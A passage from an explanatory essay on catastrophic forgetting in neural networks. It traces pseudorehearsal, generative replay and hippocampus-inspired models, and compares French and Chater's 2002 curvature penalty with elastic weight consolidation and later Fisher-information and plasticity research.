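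They write that random noise is enough for tasks as simple as pairing two binary patterns, but that nobody had shown earlier forms of pseudorehearsal working on realistic, high-dimensional inputs. They cite work by Robins and by Ans and Rousset for those methods. They cite French only for his 1999 review, not for his 1997 network, which had used pseudopatterns in much the same way.

Shin and colleagues present their system as a dual model inspired by the hippocampus, but it divides the work differently from French's. French used one area for new knowledge and another for old, whereas Shin and colleagues use a generator to produce inputs and a solver to produce answers, and both learn every task. Only the previous generator and solver, which supply the rehearsal material, keep old knowledge separate from new. Shin and colleagues note that these can be a past copy of the same system.

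### Two-memory models since 2016

Kumaran and colleagues cite French's 1999 review on catastrophic interference. Their main example of replay in machine learning is the Deep Q-Network, a program that learned to play a range of Atari games at a human level. It stored real data from recent play and trained on random samples of it while it continued to play. Without replay, its performance fell to 30% or less of the original level.

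This is rehearsal in its simplest form. Sampling from the store also breaks up the sequence of moments in a game. Consecutive moments are very similar, and training on them in order can make learning unstable. The fall in performance therefore doesn't measure forgetting alone.

Later work returned to generated material. In 2020, Gido van de Ven and colleagues published brain-inspired replay, which generates compressed internal representations instead of complete images. Jun, Marupudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems*, object that this method saves a separate copy of the generator after every task, which they consider implausible as a model of the brain. French had criticized his own weight copying on similar grounds.

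Jun and colleagues built a model with two parts. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and reconstruct them, plays the role of the neocortex. A modern Hopfield network, which stores individual patterns and retrieves them from partial or noisy cues, plays the role of the hippocampus. After the model had learned the first pair of digits, they stored compressed versions of 5% of the images, about 600, in the Hopfield network. To make the model rehearse, they gave the Hopfield network random noise. It settled on a stored pattern, which the autoencoder turned back into an image.

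After the model had learned all ten digits in pairs, a separate classifier correctly identified 89.71% of the test images it reconstructed. The figure was 95.55% for an autoencoder trained on every digit at once and 67.75% for one trained in sequence without replay. Random inputs work here, though they failed for Shin and colleagues, because the Hopfield network turns the noise into something it has stored. But that makes the method closer to keeping a sample of old data than to Robins's pseudopatterns, which need no stored examples.

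Jun and colleagues also found that the Hopfield network kept images of the same digit further apart, while the autoencoder was better at reconstructing images with the centre blacked out. The theory of complementary learning systems would predict this difference, but it is not evidence that the model needed both parts, because the sequential comparison had no replay. French's experiments had the same gap 28 years earlier, and Jun and colleagues cite none of his work.

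Rehearsal of this kind preserves knowledge more easily than it restores it. Zhou, Yeung and Schapiro (2023), in *Self-recovery of memory via generative replay*, tested a system that, after learning, trained only on examples it had generated, much as a brain might during sleep. Standard generative replay did not change its accuracy, because the solver had labelled the examples itself. Its answers already matched the targets, so there was no error to correct. The same would apply to French's network immediately after weight copying, when its two areas are identical.

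Zhou and colleagues then built a single network that generates an image with a label and afterwards processes the image again from the start. Its second answer can differ from the first, and the network can learn from the difference. This offline training raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points when the network had learned the digits in pairs and had to choose among all ten. The gain was about nine points on a harder set of photographs with 100 categories. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy on the digits fell by 26 points. They cite Robins's 1995 paper and French's 1999 review.

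Language models can rehearse without a separate generator because they learn to produce text like their training data. Marek and colleagues' method, described earlier, relies on this. Like Shin and colleagues, they replaced random inputs with realistic ones. Their method also shows that a single network can supply its own rehearsal material, without a second network to act as a hippocampus.

### People and rats

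The case for two memories rests partly on how differently people and early networks forget. In Barnes and Underwood's experiment, volunteers could still recall more than half of the first list once their recall of the second had stopped improving. In McCloskey and Cohen's version, the network lost almost all of the first list before it gave any correct answers from the second.

Having both a hippocampus and a neocortex does not always prevent this kind of loss. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly report unpublished findings by the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich that practising highly repetitive movements made neurons in the relevant part of the sensory cortex respond much more alike, and that control of the limb broke down. Therapy that alternated between different exercises could correct the problem in monkeys and people. McClelland and his colleagues saw this as confirmation that focused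 practice can damage what a brain has learned, and that interleaving helps.

The rats described in French's 1999 review may be another example. After learning an 8-second interval, they relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had first learned it. The experimenters measured when each rat pressed a lever fastest, which showed when it most expected food.

The result is weaker than it first appears. French's evidence is that the rats adjusted no faster from 8 seconds back to 40 than they had from 40 to 8. These are different adjustments, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test how quickly the rats relearned the 40-second interval. The rats also had no reason to keep expecting food at 40 seconds once it was arriving at 8, so a rat might have remembered the old interval and still needed time to discover that it applied again.

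Even if the forgetting was real, it might not count against the theory of complementary learning systems. McClelland and his colleagues noted that animals with hippocampal damage can still learn some simple links between a cue and a reward. If rats also learn the timing of food without relying on the hippocampus, the experiment provides little evidence about how the hippocampus protects other memories.

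The comparison with the rats that first learned the two intervals together is more informative. Those rats could still switch rapidly after training on one interval alone. Both groups had a hippocampus and a neocortex, so the difference between them must have come from the training.

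## How much of elastic weight consolidation was already in French's work?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects old knowledge without rehearsal by penalizing changes to important weights. French tried to protect individual weights in 1991, and in 2002 he and Nick Chater published a penalty very close to EWC's.

In a 1991 technical report, *Differential hardening of link weights*, French and T. C. Jones tried giving different connections different learning rates. French reported that this worked well on very small networks but did not scale to larger ones, and he turned to activation sharpening instead. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe EWC similarly, as selectively slowing learning on the weights that matter for old tasks. They also give a formula for how much each weight matters, which French came close to in 2002.

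### French and Chater's penalty

French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, wanted to keep an approximation of the old error surface after the old data had gone. Suppose that learning the old patterns has brought the network to the weights w₀. Close to w₀, a Taylor series gives the error on those patterns as

E(w) ≈ E(w₀) + E′(w₀)(w − w₀) + ½(w − w₀)ᵀH(w − w₀)

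Training has brought the network to a minimum, so the slope E′(w₀) is zero and the middle term disappears. H is the Hessian, a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, and it describes how steeply the error rises as the weights move away from w₀. To learn a new pattern, the network reduces the new error plus α times this approximation of the old one. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = −η[αH(w − w₀) + ∂E_new/∂w]

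where η is the learning rate. The first term pulls the weights back towards w₀ and the second pulls them towards the new pattern.

Calculating H would normally require the old patterns, but French and Chater used pseudopatterns. For squared error, each entry of H has two parts. One is a product of output gradients, and the other contains the difference between the network's output and its target. The target of a pseudopattern is the network's own output, so that difference is zero and only the first part remains:

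Hᵢⱼ = Σₚ Σₙ (∂yₙᵖ/∂wᵢ)(∂yₙᵖ/∂wⱼ)

Here p indexes the pseudopatterns and n the output units. Passing the pseudopatterns through the network shows how sensitive its outputs are to each weight. The network does not train on them, whereas French's 1997 network did.

In the first of two experiments, a network with 32 hidden units learned four patterns and then four others that French and Chater designed to interfere with the first set as much as possible. After standard training, the average error on the first set was 0.80, and the network answered 10.25% of those patterns correctly. With the penalty, the error was 0.38, and the network answered 67.5% correctly. It also relearned the first set in 42% fewer passes through the data.

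In the second experiment, a network with three hidden units learned the voting records of 20 members of Congress, one at a time. The penalty lowered the average error on the 20 records by only 0.05. It had a larger effect on relearning, which took an average of 16.9 epochs per record, compared with 30.8 after standard training. French and Chater concluded that the network still forgot, but less deeply. They compared their method only with standard training, so the experiments don't show whether calculating H works better than rehearsing the pseudopatterns.

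The main drawback is the size of H, which grows with the square of the number of weights. The voting network had 51 connections between units, so H needed about 2,600 entries. French and Chater pointed out that an existing approximation keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, with one entry per weight, and that pseudopatterns could supply this diagonal too. They left this version for future work.

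### What EWC changed

When a network has learned task A and begins task B, EWC minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θ*_A,ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ is the Fisher information for that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that holds each weight near its old value and is stiffer for important weights.

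Kirkpatrick et al. derive the quadratic penalty from Bayes' rule. The data from task A make some settings of the weights more probable than others, and this distribution becomes the starting point for task B. It is too complicated to calculate for a large network, so they replace it with a Gaussian centred on the learned weights. The Gaussian is narrow for a weight that cannot move far without making the old data improbable. Its negative logarithm is the quadratic penalty. In *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, Huszár (2017) obtains the same Gaussian from a second-order Taylor series around the learned weights. French and Chater had started from the same series.

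The Fisher information measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to a change in its weights. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) defines Fᵢ, the value for weight i, as the average squared derivative of an answer's log probability with respect to that weight. The average is over inputs from the old task and answers drawn from the network's own predictions for those inputs. The full matrix has an entry for each pair of weights, which averages the product of their two derivatives instead of the square.

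For squared error, this turns out to be French and Chater's matrix. Treat the network as predicting a normal distribution with variance 1 around each output yₙ. For a drawn answer t, the derivative of the log probability is

Σₙ (tₙ − yₙ) ∂yₙ/∂wᵢ

Multiply the derivatives for two weights and average over the possible answers. The product of two differences (tₙ − yₙ) averages 1 when both come from the same output unit and 0 when they come from different ones, which leaves

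Fᵢⱼ = average over inputs of Σₙ (∂yₙ/∂wᵢ)(∂yₙ/∂wⱼ)

French and Chater summed the same products instead of averaging them, but adjusting α can compensate for that. The two real differences are that they used random inputs, while EWC uses data from the old task, and that they kept the whole matrix, while EWC keeps only the diagonal.

A two-weight network like the earlier one, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows why the choice of inputs matters. In task A, the input (1, 0) should give 1, and training from zero weights produces the weights (1, 0). In task B, the input (1, 1) should give 3, so the two weights must add up to 3. Task A's input multiplies w₂ by 0, so the Fisher information is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. EWC therefore holds w₁ in place and reaches the weights (1, 2), which satisfy both tasks.

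Suppose instead that the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. Both diagonal entries of the matrix are then 1/3, and the other two are 1/4. The penalty protects the two weights equally, and a network that fully learns task B ends with weights (2, 1), the same weights it would have reached with no penalty. Its output for task A is 2 instead of 1. A penalty computed from random inputs protects the network's response to every possible input, including many that task A never involved.

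French and Chater's method can also preserve old learning better than EWC does. In the earlier example, the network learns that (1, 1) should give 1 and then that (1, 0) should give 0. The old input used both weights equally, so EWC's diagonal penalty holds each near 0.5 separately. The second lesson forces w₁ to 0, w₂ stays where it is, and the output for (1, 1) falls to 0.5, just as it would without a penalty. French and Chater's off-diagonal entries allow a rise in one weight to make up for a fall in the other. With the same random inputs as before, w₂ rises to 0.875, so the output for (1, 1) is also 0.875.

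Later methods have restored some of what the diagonal leaves out. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, keep blocks of the matrix and factorise them to make them practical to use. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) approximates the whole matrix with a single vector multiplied by itself. Diffusion models, a type of image generator, provide this vector with almost no extra computation.

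The 2002 paper already contained most of the mathematics of EWC, including a penalty for moving away from the learned weights, a method that used only first derivatives, and a suggested diagonal version. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used real task data, gave the penalty a Bayesian justification and showed that it worked on much larger networks.

### Digits and Atari games

The first test used images of handwritten digits. For each new task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random way, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With plain SGD, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty that protected every weight equally reduced the forgetting but kept the weights from changing enough to learn the second task. EWC learned new tasks while keeping high accuracy on the old ones, and its error rate rose only modestly as the number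 of tasks increased.

They also tested EWC on Atari games. In each experiment, a single network learned ten games, which came in random order and returned several times. Each game was worth at most 1 point, given for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned to play several of the games but scored lower than ten separate networks.

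In the Atari test, the system combined EWC with a replay memory for each game it recognised and a small number of game-specific parameters. It relied on replay in the short term and EWC in the long term, so the result does not clearly show weight protection replacing rehearsal.

To explain the shortfall, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on one game and added noise to its weights. Noise that mostly spared the important weights did less harm than uniform noise, which supports their measure of importance. But they also tried noise that should have had no effect on the output, and it did as much harm as the noise that mostly spared the important weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

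Kirkpatrick and colleagues call French and Chater's approach slow because it "requires re-computing the curvature at each sample". This describes the voting experiment, in which French and Chater calculated a new matrix before each record, but in their other experiment they needed only one matrix for a whole set of new patterns. The size of the matrix is a better objection. The digit network had two hidden layers of 400 units and roughly 480,000 weights, so a full matrix would have had about 230 billion entries. The diagonal version proposed in 2002 would have avoided this, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues don't mention it when they discuss the paper.

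### More than two tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested keeping a separate penalty for each of the first two, anchored at the weights the network had when it finished that task. Huszár objected that this counts the first task twice. The network learned the second task under a penalty for moving away from the first task's weights, so its new weights already reflect the first task. Keeping another penalty anchored at the older weights favours the tasks it learned earliest.

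Huszár's correction uses a single penalty, anchored at the most recent weights, and sums the importance values from all earlier tasks, so the storage it needs does not grow with the number of tasks. He also noted that tuning λ separately for each task could hide the bias in experiments. In a 2018 reply, EWC's developers accepted that the two forms differ for more than two tasks, but maintained that their own was empirically valid.

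French and Chater had used a single anchor from the start. Before each new record, they calculated the curvature at the network's current weights from fresh pseudopatterns. They replaced the old matrix with the new one, whereas Huszár would have added the two, because they assumed that the current network's responses reflect everything it has learned.

### Estimating importance

The original EWC paper does not explain in detail how to compute the Fisher information, and van de Ven found several methods in use. The exact method uses every possible answer to each input, weighted by the probability the network gives it. Versions that need less computation draw one answer at random or use only the correct answer, which gives the "empirical Fisher". Some popular software libraries simplify further by summing the gradients of a batch before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs can cancel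 out.

Van de Ven compared these methods on small colour photographs in ten categories, which the network learned two at a time. Over 30 runs, average accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the exact calculation and 83.3% with the empirical Fisher. Limiting the exact calculation to 500 examples gave 84.6% and took much less time. On handwritten digits, every version reached about 99%, but the batched one needed a λ orders of magnitude larger. A value of λ from one paper may therefore be useless in another, and van de Ven thinks many published results for EWC could be improved.

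The empirical Fisher has a further flaw, which Wiest (2026) describes in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*. It weights each old example by the size of its error gradient, so examples that the network has learned well barely count, even though later training can still make the network forget them. In the example with two tasks, the network's answer is exactly right after task A, so the gradient is zero and the empirical Fisher gives no importance to either weight. EWC would then provide no protection, and training on task B would move the weights to (2, 1).

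Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, also attribute EWC's weak results to vanishing gradients and inaccurate importance estimates, and propose a change to how EWC calculates importance. French and Chater's formula avoids the problem Wiest describes because it contains output gradients but no error. It still has a milder version of the same weakness, because their sigmoid output units respond less to weight changes when their output is close to 0 or 1.

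Good results may not require exact importance values. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaced the Fisher information with the running record of squared gradients that optimisers such as Adam already keep during training. This record did slightly better than the Fisher information in three sets of continual-learning tests, and both did significantly better than protecting every weight equally.

### Weight protection and replay

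In Gido van de Ven's tests, the network knew which task each image belonged to and only had to choose between two categories. EWC does much worse when classes arrive in sequence and the network must choose among all of them without being told the task. *Fishers for Free?* leaves out this setting for that reason, citing a 2019 comparison by van de Ven and Andreas Tolias. In that comparison, a network learned the ten digits in pairs. With EWC, it scored about 20% on all ten, as it would if it remembered only the last pair. With generative replay, it scored about 91%.

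A better estimate of importance would not close this gap. A network that learns 0 and 1 first and 8 and 9 last never has to tell a 0 from an 8 during training. Protecting the old weights preserves its ability to tell 0 from 1 but does not teach it to tell 0 from 8. Replay puts old and new digits into the same training set, so the network can learn to tell them apart. French's experiments on forgetting could not show this advantage, because they tested networks on what the networks had already learned.

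Weight protection needs neither stored examples nor a generator, which is a practical advantage. *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, a 2026 review, describes it as attractive for devices with limited resources, but reports that it needs careful tuning and breaks down as tasks become less compatible.

EWC remains a standard point of comparison. Benzing (2020) lists EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses as the three measures of importance that inspired most later work of this kind. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) uses EWC as a baseline for large language models, with λ set to 0.5. Van de Ven's results suggest that the strength of such a baseline depends on how it computes the Fisher information and on the choice of λ.

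### Loss of plasticity

A network whose weights never change forgets nothing, but it fails as a continual learner because it can't learn anything new. Too strong a penalty on changing the weights has nearly the same effect. Networks can also become worse at learning without any penalty. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that ordinary deep networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lost the ability to learn new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. Researchers call this decline "loss of plasticity".

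*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes two forms of plasticity loss. The network may become unable to fit new training data, or it may fit them but do poorly on examples it has not seen. One suspected cause is that weights grow during training, so each update changes them by a smaller proportion. Raising the learning rate again can restore some of the lost ability. *FIRE* (2026) lists other warning signs, including units that have stopped responding and internal representations that vary in fewer and fewer ways. Some remedies partly reset the weights, which can destroy old knowledge.

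The problem may be less serious outside the laboratory. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that most experiments switch abruptly from one task to the next, and that networks lose less plasticity when the change is gradual.

Exact recognition and savings both test old material, so neither can detect loss of plasticity. One alternative is to measure how well a network learns each new task. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that this works only if the tasks are equally difficult. It instead tests whether a model that has trained for a long time can still improve on new data within a fixed training budget.

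French and Chater recorded how long their network took to learn each new voting record. The first few records took longer with the penalty than with standard training, probably because the penalty was protecting random starting weights that held no knowledge yet. The difference soon disappeared. They shuffled the records for every run, which evened out differences in difficulty. However, a series of 20 records is too short to show whether the network would eventually have stopped learning.
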